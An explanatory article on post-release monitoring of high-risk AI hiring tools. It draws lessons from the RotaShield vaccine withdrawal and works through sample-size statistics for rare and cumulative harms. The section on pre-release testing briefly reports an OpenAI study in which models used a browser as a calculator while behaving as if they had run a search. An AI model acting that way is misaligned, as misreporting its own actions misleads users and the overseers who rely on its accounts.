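# Monitoring high-risk AI systems after release for rare and cumulative harms

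## Why some harms appear only after many uses

Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of data about a product once people are using it. Drug regulators have relied on it for decades, but it is newer for artificial intelligence (AI). It matters most for AI systems that help decide who gets a job, loan, benefit or treatment. Some of the harm these systems do is too rare, too small in each decision or too widely spread to show up in tests before release.

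In a hypothetical example, a software company trains a CV-screening tool on past job applications and tests it on 5,000 CVs that were not in the training data. The scores agree well with the judgement of experienced recruiters, and men and women pass at almost the same rate, so the company starts selling the tool. Two years later, 300 employers use it to screen a total of two million applications a year.

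The vocabulary for such a case comes mostly from the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, published in 2024. Under *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, the software company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Each employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. A firm that builds a screening tool for its own recruiters is both. The tool is a high-risk AI system because the Act attaches special duties to certain uses, including hiring, credit, welfare and medical devices, whether or not anyone has found the particular tool dangerous. The duties for hiring tools apply from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026.

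The provider or an outside body carries out a conformity assessment before release to check that the system meets the legal requirements. After release, the provider carries out post-market monitoring, gathering experience from actual use and looking for anything that needs correcting. The company in the example could test its tool carefully, get a good result and pass the conformity assessment honestly, and the tool could still harm people in ways that only monitoring has a chance of catching.

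### Rare harm and cumulative harm

Suppose that once in every 100,000 applications, the tool mistakes the line "taught mathematics in a prison" for a criminal record and gives the applicant a score near zero. A test on 5,000 CVs will most likely contain no such case, but two million applications a year will contain about twenty. This is a rare harm, one that occurs in a very small share of uses but is serious for the person affected. Anyone who opens the right file can at least see that something went wrong.

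No single file shows a cumulative harm, because the harm builds up from many decisions that each look minor or acceptable alone. Suppose a CV-screening tool forwards 50 of every 100 men and 48 of every 100 women with comparable CVs to a recruiter. An employer with 200 applicants, half of them women, gets a list with two fewer women than men, which a recruiter could reasonably put down to chance. Distinguishing a gap of that size from chance takes thousands of applications from each group. Over two million applications, half of them from women, the same gap means that a human reads 20,000 fewer applications from women than from men.

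Real figures of this kind are scarce because vendors rarely let outsiders examine their systems. An exception is pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the software's recommendations for about 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black candidates and 58.3 percent of those from white candidates. The ratio was about 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold below which US guidance sees grounds for a closer look. But of the 772 individual positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, 10.6 percent had a ratio below 0.8 by more than chance would explain. If the software had recommended every group at the rate of the most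 successful one in positions with such gaps, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have been recommended.

About 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race, and a gap in recommendations does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. But the study shows that pooling more data can also hide gaps, so a monitor has to check both the total and the individual places. In the imaginary example, a small gap exists everywhere and becomes visible only in the total, whereas at pymetrics larger gaps in some places disappeared in the total.

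Cumulative harm can also fall on one person. An applicant with an odd gap in her career might apply to thirty employers that all bought the same screening tool and get the same low score each time. In the pymetrics data, people were rejected everywhere they applied more often than they would have been if employers had decided independently. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, named this pattern "outcome homogenization".

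People dispute whether this is a wrong or just bad luck. The applicant may really be unsuited to the jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues could not rule that out because they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. Replacing the shared tool might also just shift the exclusion to somebody else. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out a version of the complaint that accounts for this second worry: people shut out everywhere could reasonably reject the arrangement, provided that a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce such exclusion and not just relocate it. That condition is partly empirical, and checking it requires data from many employers.

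### Why tests before release miss them

The simplest reason is that a test contains too few cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a failure may not appear in testing even when the test inputs are of exactly the same kind as the real ones, because real use involves so many more of them. Dividing the test data by group leaves even fewer cases in each. A set of 5,000 CVs may include only a few dozen from women over 55 with foreign degrees.

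Bigger and more realistic tests before release can still miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the misbehaviour in those replies and later compared the count with what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed after release by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. That is a good result for common failures, but the researchers acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation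 of 1 million.

Another reason is that real people and settings differ from those in the test. Williams and colleagues' largest error involved models that used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. For one new model, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of the discrepancy to differences between the simulated and live environments, while the conversations had changed much less.

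Differences of this sort arise with every new customer of a hiring tool. Several studies have found that language models, the technology behind chatbots, modestly favour female applicants when they assess CVs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) discusses work by Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found instead that ChatGPT carried the gendered wording of job advertisements into its evaluations of candidates. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the advertisement, which comes from the employer, not the provider.

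Recruiters are part of the setting too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI systems that preferred some races over others. Even when the bias was only moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. If a provider assumes that its customers' staff will catch the tool's mistakes, testing the scores alone cannot support that assumption.

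The pymetrics case suggests how wide the distance between a sound check and a sound result can be. The company tried to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers whose study it funded confirmed that the training of seven models included a constraint against group disparities. The gaps that Bommasani and colleagues later found arose among the people who actually applied. (Nothing shows that those seven models were among the ones with gaps.)

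Other effects arise only across deployments, so testing one system at one employer cannot reveal them. At pymetrics, 42 models each served more than one company. A person who applied to two companies with the same model got identical scores from both, though she might fairly have expected two separate assessments. Different models were not fully independent either, since pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. Different AI systems can also affect one another, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives as an example of something developers cannot anticipate before release. According to *Recital 155* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, post-market monitoring should include such interactions where relevant.

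Finally, both the system and the conditions in which it is used change after testing. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes an illustrative case in which a hospital emergency department uses a system to sort patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in far more elderly patients than the training data contained. The provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy holds steady, but the system's explanations to clinicians get worse, which a monitor that tracked only accuracy would not have detected.

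Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate tests for a change in the incoming data (drift) and for a fall in performance. Separate tests make sense because the patients or applicants can change without the system performing worse. Drift can also be large without any new release. In the OpenAI data, the rate of each type of misbehaviour typically varied more within the life of one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions account for an unknown part of this variation.

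Users adapt as well. Applicants now write CVs with chatbots, and employers screen them with similar models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) presents evidence that a language model screening CVs favours those it wrote over equivalent ones written by people or other models. A provider that tested its tool on CVs from before chatbots could not have detected this preference. Once the tool is in use, an applicant's chances depend partly on which chatbot she uses.

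### Who holds which data

Monitoring could in principle find all of this, since the evidence exists, but different parties hold different parts of it. For a hiring tool, the usual division is roughly as follows.

| Party | Holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Scores from many employers, test results, a record of updates | Who got an interview or a job, and how they then performed |
| Deployer | Applications, scores and hiring outcomes for its own vacancies | What happened to the same people at other employers |
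| Applicant | Her own CV and history, and the rejection | The score, the reason for it, and often the fact that a tool was involved |

The provider is best placed to spot repeated rejection, because only its records follow one person across employers, but it can't easily judge whether a rejection was a mistake. Even with access to the vendor's files, Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how hiring managers had used the recommendations or whom they had hired. An employer knows this only for its own vacancies, where a small disparity looks like noise. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found the same complaint across the field, that each party has partial information and that neither the incentives nor the channels for sharing it are well developed.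 Customers' contracts and privacy law can prevent sharing even when both sides want it.

Both companies' files lack information needed to check whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority or disabled people, namely which applicants belong to those groups. European data protection law restricts the processing of this information, and applicants can hardly consent freely when the employer asking is about to judge them. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent third party, such as a research centre, ask applicants for the information after they have heard the result. The third party splits each answer into two numbers that mean nothing separately, keeps one, sends the other to the employer and deletes the original. A secure calculation then combines the two numbers and releases only figures for whole groups.

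The job platform InfoJobs built a demonstrator and ran it over 1.78 million applications in about 46 minutes, so the computing time is manageable. Participation may be the obstacle, because applicants volunteer the data. If members of a minority are less willing to do so, the figures for that minority will be noisy and skewed. The scheme also leaves the employer to report any problem to the provider.

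Reports from the people affected can sometimes fill the gap for rare harms. The prison teacher knows that she has no criminal record, and if she learns why she failed, she can complain. Cumulative harm gives people much less to complain about. A woman who missed a shortlist because of a two-point gap has no way of knowing that she was one of the 20,000. Rao and colleagues cite Paeth and co-authors, who asked how incident databases can record a harm that is spread over thousands of people when perhaps none of them can observe it individually.

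An applicant at least notices repeated rejection, but not its cause. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* retells the story of Kyle Behm, whom one firm after another turned down. He learned only later that all of them used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

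## The rotavirus vaccine withdrawn in 1999

RotaShield, an oral vaccine, is one of the best-documented cases of a rare harm found after release. US infants received it for less than a year before its maker stopped distributing it.

A vaccine normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen healthy volunteers, enough to notice a reaction that affects one person in ten. Phase 2 involves hundreds of people and helps researchers choose the dose. In phase 3, thousands of people get either the vaccine or a placebo, which shows how well the vaccine prevents the disease and what its more common side effects are. In a fourth phase, after approval, researchers study the vaccine in ordinary use.

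Most new vaccines are approved with safety data from about 5,000 to 10,000 people (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*). If a vaccine causes a serious illness in one extra child in 10,000, and 5,000 children receive it in the trials, there will be on average half a case caused by the vaccine. If the illness also occurs in unvaccinated children, even two or three cases are weak evidence that the vaccine causes it.

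### Fifteen reports

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea. In the 1990s it hospitalised about 50,000 American children a year and killed about 20, while worldwide it killed hundreds of thousands. About 7,000 infants received the vaccine RotaShield in studies before it was approved. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, combines 27 trials of this and similar vaccines. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another, against one of 4,633 who got a placebo. The rate was about 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated group, but with only six cases, chance could easily explain the difference.

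The trials also pointed to the wrong dose. All five vaccinated infants who developed intussusception did so after their second or third dose, but the risk later proved greatest after the first. The review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that the trials were not designed to assess this risk. The package insert still listed intussusception as a possible side effect because of the five cases, and the committee that advises CDC on vaccines recommended watching for it.

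The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved RotaShield on August 31, 1998. Doctors and families could now report suspected side effects to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which FDA and CDC run together, and manufacturers had to pass on any report they received. By July 7, 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after the vaccine. Eight of the infants needed surgery and one had 18 centimetres of bowel removed, but all the infants recovered.

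CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that July, compared the 15 reports with the background rate, meaning how often the illness occurs without the vaccine. In New York before RotaShield, hospitals had admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infant-years. The manufacturer estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June 1. Counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years, in which 14 to 16 cases would be expected by chance. VAERS had 11 cases from those weeks, so the vaccine did not appear to increase the risk.

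CDC kept investigating because it knew that doctors and parents report only some cases. The number of doses given was also uncertain. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) gives a later estimate of about 1 million, which would lower the expected number of cases to about ten. The timing looked suspicious too, since 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

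Two places with better records supplied early figures. At the health organisation Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjustment for age. That estimate was based on only one case in that week, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had five cases in vaccinated infants, all within two weeks of a dose. The rates in the first week after vaccination were similar, at 314 per 100,000 infant-years at Kaiser Permanente and 292 in Minnesota.

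CDC wrote that none of this was conclusive, but on July 16 it recommended postponing vaccination until November. Waiting would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and more data would arrive before then. The manufacturer, Wyeth, suspended distribution the same day.

The larger investigation had begun on May 27, after the first nine reports. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) compared 429 infants from 19 states who had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who did not. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high in infants 3 to 14 days after a first dose as in unvaccinated infants. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield on October 15, 1999. According to CDC, the advisory committee concluded a week later that the risk rose significantly in the first one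 to two weeks after vaccination, and it dropped its recommendation.

### The dispute over the excess risk

After this, hardly anyone doubted that the vaccine could cause intussusception, but estimates of how many extra cases it caused differed more than tenfold. CDC first estimated one extra case for every 2,500 to 5,000 vaccinated infants. Peter and Myers summarise the later studies, which experts compared at a workshop in 2001.

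| Study | Vaccinated infants per extra case |
|---|---|
| 19 states, infants with and without intussusception | 4,670 to 9,474 |
| Ten managed care organisations, vaccinated and unvaccinated infants | 11,073 |
| Total hospital admissions in 10 states | 66,000 to 302,000 |
| Total hospital admissions in 20 states | 13,500 to 31,500 |

The researchers who studied total admissions suggested that the vaccine may have triggered intussusception early in infants who would have developed it anyway, so that fewer later cases offset those in the first weeks. Murphy and colleagues did find a lower risk after three weeks, but they attributed it to a return to the normal rate among vaccinated infants, who tended to come from better-off families and had a lower risk to begin with. The workshop's expert panel found the trigger hypothesis intriguing but unproven.

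Total admissions were also an insensitive measure of the vaccine's effect. Murphy and colleagues estimated that vaccinating the whole country would raise the number of cases by 28 percent. But only about 13 percent of infants had received RotaShield, so the expected rise was around 4 percent, which normal year-to-year variation could easily hide. The ten-state study found a 4 percent rise after adjusting for a falling trend, so its data are roughly compatible with the higher risk. The panel settled on an estimate of about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000.

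That number alone was not enough to decide whether to withdraw the vaccine. In the United States, oral rehydration could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, point out that the disease killed about 500,000 children a year in Africa and Asia, and that a vaccine might have prevented most of those deaths. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* describes the effect of the US decision on countries in these regions as foreseen but unintended.

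### Designing trials around a known risk

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and the FDA now required a trial large enough to examine intussusception. Heyse and colleagues, most of them Merck employees, explain how they chose its size. They counted about 102 days of risk per infant after the three doses and used a background rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infant-years. If the vaccine did not raise the risk, they could expect about eight cases among 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo. The trial would succeed only if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk was at most 10. With eight cases in total, no more than four could be in the vaccine group.

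After each confirmed case, an independent board learned whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo. It could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the vaccine group had significantly more cases, under rules set in advance that accounted for repeated checks. If 60,000 infants were not enough to meet the success criterion, the trial would add 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000. It needed 70,000, at more than 500 sites in 11 countries, and took four years. In simulations, this design stopped the trial of a harmless vaccine 6 percent of the time and the trial of a vaccine with RotaShield's risks at least 85 percent of the time.

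RotaTeq passed its trial, with a relative risk of intussusception of 1.6 and a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix passed a trial of similar size. These trials could rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but not a much smaller one. Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2013), in *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants*, later estimated that RotaTeq causes 1.1 to 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants given a first dose. At that rate, RotaTeq would have caused about half a case among the roughly 35,000 infants who received it in the trial.

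### Searching many databases without pooling them

Yih and colleagues worked for a pilot of Sentinel, FDA's system for monitoring medical products through existing health records. The older Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC and several healthcare organisations set up in 1990, works the same way. Each organisation keeps its own patients' records but arranges them in a common format. A coordinating team writes one analysis program, each organisation runs it on its own computers, and the team combines the results. The team needs to see individual records only to check particular cases.

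The National Academies' *Vaccine Safety Research, Data Access, and Public Trust* (2005) explains that nobody can calculate precise rates from VAERS, which collects voluntary reports, because it has no defined study population. Researchers can calculate rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink because its members have records of who received a vaccine, who did not, and who later fell ill, whether or not a doctor suspected a connection. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* describes weekly checks in which researchers compare the rates of chosen illnesses after a vaccine with those in a comparison group. If the difference passes a set limit, they investigate.

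Yih and colleagues used insurance records covering 1.28 million doses of RotaTeq, including 507,874 first doses. Billing codes identified 343 possible cases of intussusception. The team obtained medical charts for 267 of them and confirmed 124, so a count based on the codes alone would have been much too high. They then compared the first week after vaccination with the fourth to sixth weeks in the same children, which controlled for sex, ethnicity and chronic illness, though they still had to adjust for age. For first doses, the risk in the first week was 9.1 times the risk in the later weeks.

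Even with half a million first doses, this comparison rested on eight cases, five in the first week and three in the later period. The confidence interval ran from 2.2 to 39. An earlier Datalink study of 309,844 first doses had found no significant increase, but could not rule out an increase of up to 1.5 per 100,000. A later Datalink study, summarised in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *intussusception and rotavirus vaccination*, again found no link with RotaTeq but estimated 5.3 extra cases per 100,000 for Rotarix. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* cites one to two per 100,000 for both vaccines, which stayed in use.

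Voluntary reports remain useful for harms that nobody has thought to put on the list, but the number of reports depends on people's reasons for reporting. In October 2026 the US health department (HHS) announced a plan that includes paying doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). An HHS spokesperson had told KFF Health News, for *What RFK Jr. Isn’t Talking About*, that VAERS and the Datalink were "designed to fail". In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott replies that payments will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not more people are injured. He notes that the 15 RotaShield reports were useful because they were followed by studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants.

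### How far the comparison with AI holds

RotaShield is more like the CV tool that misclassifies a prison teacher as a criminal than the one with a two-point gap between men and women. Each sick infant had a condition that an X-ray could confirm, and it usually appeared within a week of a recorded dose. Discrimination between men and women, by contrast, shows up only when an investigator compares groups of similarly qualified applicants.

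Finding a comparison group is also a problem. CDC could compare vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones, but an employer that runs every application through a tool has no unscreened applicants. The natural substitute is recruiters' earlier decisions, which may also have been biased.

RotaShield also stayed the same from the first dose to the last, whereas a provider may retrain an AI system every night, as in Ferrario's hospital example. Data on one version may then reveal little about the next. If a tool handles two million applications a year and changes every month, each version handles about 167,000. Pooling the versions restores the larger sample, but averaging a harmful version with eleven harmless ones could hide the harm.

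AI is in some respects easier to study than a vaccine. Nobody knew exactly how many infants had received RotaShield, but a provider's servers can log every use of an AI system. An investigator with access to a stored version of a CV-scoring system can also submit the same CV twice under different names, whereas no doctor can give the same infant both the vaccine and the placebo. That experiment detects a direct effect of the name, but it can't show what recruiters do with the scores or what happens to a person whom several employers reject.

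### Drug-style approval for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency with the power to keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe and effective. He argued that lawsuits and criminal law, which act after harm occurs, would not cope with complex algorithms. The rotavirus history gives his argument some support. Apart from the regulator's power to refuse approval, Merck had little commercial reason to study 70,000 infants for one rare side effect. Regulators also obtained further studies after approval, covering some 134,000 more infants according to Heyse and colleagues. People harmed by a product sold without approval would have had to produce such evidence themselves.

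Critics doubt that an agency could define what it had approved. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a historian of FDA, examines FDA-style approval for the most capable general-purpose models. It lists as problems the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about the harms, and the spread of responsibility among many companies. A hiring tool has a narrower purpose, so an agency could approve it for a stated use, much as FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, and require new tests after major changes. But those tests would also delay updates that correct a harm.

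Delay is a more general objection, since a four-year trial would outlast many AI products. But software trials can be faster. A tool that handles two million applications a year processes 70,000 in about two weeks, and a trial could begin with a small share of them. Finding out whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well takes much longer. If the tool is fairer than the recruiters it replaces, the wait harms applicants, as it harmed children in poor countries after RotaShield was withdrawn.

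Approval may also give false assurance, since RotaShield had passed its trials and been approved. Defenders of approval can answer that the vaccine left the market within fourteen months, partly because regulators knew from the trials what to watch for. That supports combining approval with monitoring but does little to support relying on approval alone.

An agency for algorithms would also have to decide how large a gap between groups to tolerate. The limit of 10 in the RotaTeq trial was a similar judgement about acceptable uncertainty, and FDA's advisers approved it unanimously in May 2000, before the first infant enrolled. The agency could set its limits in advance too, but it would first have to choose between competing definitions of fairness, whereas the trial's doctors had a clear definition of intussusception.

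## How many uses it takes to detect a rare or small effect

The hypothetical CV-screening tool from the first section passed a test on 5,000 CVs and now handles two million applications a year for 300 employers. All the figures for it below are invented, but the calculations are standard ones that a provider or regulator could run on a real tool. They show roughly who could detect which harm, and how soon.

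### When no case has turned up yet

Suppose that the tool makes some serious error with probability p in each application, independently of the others. The probability that n applications contain no error at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

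(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the borderline value of p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications. If the tool processes 5,000 CVs without an error, its error rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. At two million applications a year, that rate would affect 1,200 people.

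The same formula gives the number of uses needed to see a harm at least once. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses, it takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95 percent chance of at least one case. The 300 employers together process that many applications in less than a week, but an average employer, with about 6,700 applications a year, needs four and a half years. The error with the prison teacher occurs once in 100,000 applications, so the same chance requires about 300,000 applications, which takes the provider eight weeks and the average employer 45 years.

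This assumes that somebody recognises the error when it happens. In the tool's records, the prison teacher looks like any other applicant with a low score. If reviewers notice only one such error in ten, they need ten times as many applications for the same assurance.

Adding up the limits from many small error-free records can also overstate the possible error rate. If 300 employers have each seen no errors in 100 applications, each can rule out only an error rate above about three in 100. Adding up those limits gives an upper limit of about 900 errors in 30,000 applications, whereas pooling the records first gives a limit of about three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds the pessimism built into each one.

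### When the harm also happens without the tool

A single case proves little if recruiters make the same mistake. Suppose recruiters confuse an applicant with somebody of the same name once in 10,000 applications, and the tool does so twice. To detect the difference, an investigator has to compare a large number of applications screened by each.

How large depends on two choices. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level reports a difference, in either direction, in 5 percent of studies where none exists. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size if it does exist, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. With rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

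n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two groups. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

If the tool makes 2 mix-ups per 10,000 applications and recruiters make 1, an investigator would need about 235,000 applications per group to detect the difference, and could expect 47 mix-ups by the tool and 23 or 24 by the recruiters. If the tool's rate were 3 in 10,000, about 78,000 applications per group would be enough.

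The tool processes 235,000 applications in six weeks, but no employer will have recruiters read another 235,000 by hand for comparison. If old records give a reliable background rate, the investigator can skip the second group and needs only about 120,000 applications screened by the tool. The result then depends on the accuracy of those records, and few companies count their recruiters' mix-ups.

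### A one-point gap in selection rates

The same formula works for cumulative harm. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes on to a recruiter, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool passes on 10 percent of men and 9 percent of equally qualified women, the impact ratio for women is 0.9, which is above the four-fifths threshold in US guidance.

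Detecting this gap takes about 13,500 applicants per group. That is far fewer than for the mix-ups, because selection is a common event, but far more than most employers have. An employer with 500 men and 500 women can expect to shortlist 50 men and 45 women. Its test has a power of about 8 percent, so about 11 times out of 12 the employer will find no significant gap and can truthfully report that.

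The occasional significant result from such a small sample is also misleading. With 500 applicants per group, a gap has to reach about 3.6 points to be significant, so any employer that detects the one-point gap will overestimate it more than threefold. About 7 percent of the significant results will wrongly show a disadvantage for men.

If fifty such employers pool their data, they have 25,000 applicants per group and about 97 percent power to detect the gap. This is the main statistical argument for letting a provider or regulator see data from many employers. But the 97 percent figure holds only if the gap is the same at every employer and every application comes from a different person.

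Controlled experiments need fewer cases, though mostly because they are designed to detect larger effects. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks such as hiring and lending by comparing how they treat matched cases. In its hiring test, twelve matched sets give a 77 percent chance of detecting a large effect (a standardised difference of 0.8) and a 33 percent chance of detecting a medium one (0.5). Detecting the medium effect reliably takes about fifty sets.

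### Why fifty employers are not one large employer

Employers differ in how selective they are and in who applies to them. In the example below, the tool treats women slightly better than men at both employers.

| | Men passed on | Women passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 1,600 of 8,000 (20%) | 440 of 2,000 (22%) |
| Employer B | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 480 of 8,000 (6%) |
| Both together | 1,700 of 10,000 (17%) | 920 of 10,000 (9.2%) |

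In the pooled figures, women seem to do far worse because most of them applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With other numbers, pooling could also hide a real disadvantage.

The remedy is stratification: comparing men and women within each employer and then averaging the differences. Here the average difference is 1.5 points in women's favor. A careful analyst would also stratify by type of job, since one company may be hiring both engineers and receptionists.

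Changes over time can distort a comparison in much the same way. When researchers tested methods for the US vaccine databases, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had led them to expect the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that recorded seizures at individual sites showed strong trends over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. An employer could make the same mistake when comparing a hiring tool with the recruiters it replaced, if the employer began keeping better records when it installed the tool.

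Stratification doesn't help when the average hides differences between employers. Suppose that ten of the fifty employers have a gap of five points, 10 percent against 5, and the other forty have none. The average gap is still one point, and the pooled test will probably detect it, but it can't show which employers are responsible. Separate tests can. With 500 applicants per group, the test for each employer has about 85 percent power to detect a five-point gap, so separate tests would find eight or nine of the ten employers, along with about two false alarms among the other forty. The pymetrics data, with large gaps at some positions and a modest one overall, looked more like this case than like a uniform gap.

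### The same people, missing people and small groups

The pooled test loses more power when the same people apply to several employers. Suppose each person applies to five of the fifty employers and always gets the same result, as can happen when employers share a model. The 25,000 applications per group then come from 5,000 people and carry no more information than one application from each. The test's power drops from 97 percent to about 40 percent.

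An analyst who overlooks the repetition has a worse problem, because they will overestimate how precise the data are. In this example, if there were no real gap, they would still find a statistically significant one about 38 percent of the time. The analyst can avoid this by counting people instead of applications, or by using a method that accounts for repeated applicants. Both require an identifier for each person that stays the same across employers, which only the provider is likely to have.

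Missing demographic data would be a smaller problem if it were missing at random. If 60 percent of applicants don't state their sex, 10,000 per group remain, and the power falls to about 67 percent. More applications would make up for the lost power, but they would not correct the bias that arises if the decision to answer depends on the result. Suppose men and women both pass at a rate of 10 percent, and 40 percent of the men answer, whatever their result. Among women, 40 percent of those rejected answer, but only 36 percent of those who passed. The women's selection rate then appears to be 9.1 percent. This false difference of 0.9 points is nearly as large as the one-point gap, and more applicants would only make it look more certain.

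Testing many subgroups raises the chance of a false alarm, and correcting for this requires more data. An analyst who runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each test uses a level of 0.25 percent. The number of applicants needed to detect the one-point gap then rises from 13,500 to about 25,700 per group.

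Comparing a minority with a much larger group also reduces power. If 5 percent of 50,000 applicants belong to a minority, the power to detect the same one-point gap is 40 percent, compared with 97 percent for two equal groups. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports similar trouble with a test that compares how accurately a model ranks people in two groups. This accuracy is usually measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 500 people per group, the test reached 80 percent power only for AUC differences of at least 0.1, a large gap. When groups or outcomes were unbalanced, power stayed low even with 2,000 people in the test set.

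In a very small group, even the most extreme outcome is not significant evidence of a disadvantage. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large the group must be. If a system rejects 90 percent of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because 35 people with the ordinary 90 percent risk would all be rejected by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. An employer with 1,000 applicants may never have 35 who are women over 55 with foreign degrees.

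Ferrara and colleagues object to the common practice of applying one threshold to groups of every size, because it treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They propose a significance test instead. The test prevents false accusations based on a handful of people, but it will rarely produce a finding for the smallest groups. For those groups, a monitor has to rely on complaints, controlled experiments or a reading of individual files.

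### Looking more than once

The calculations so far assume that the analyst collects a planned amount of data and tests it once. Monitoring usually involves repeated tests. For example, a provider's dashboard might repeat the test every month and turn red when the gap becomes significant.

Each time monitors test the data, they risk another false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall risk of a false alarm in a clinical trial where two treatments are equally good and researchers test at the 5 percent level each time.

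| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

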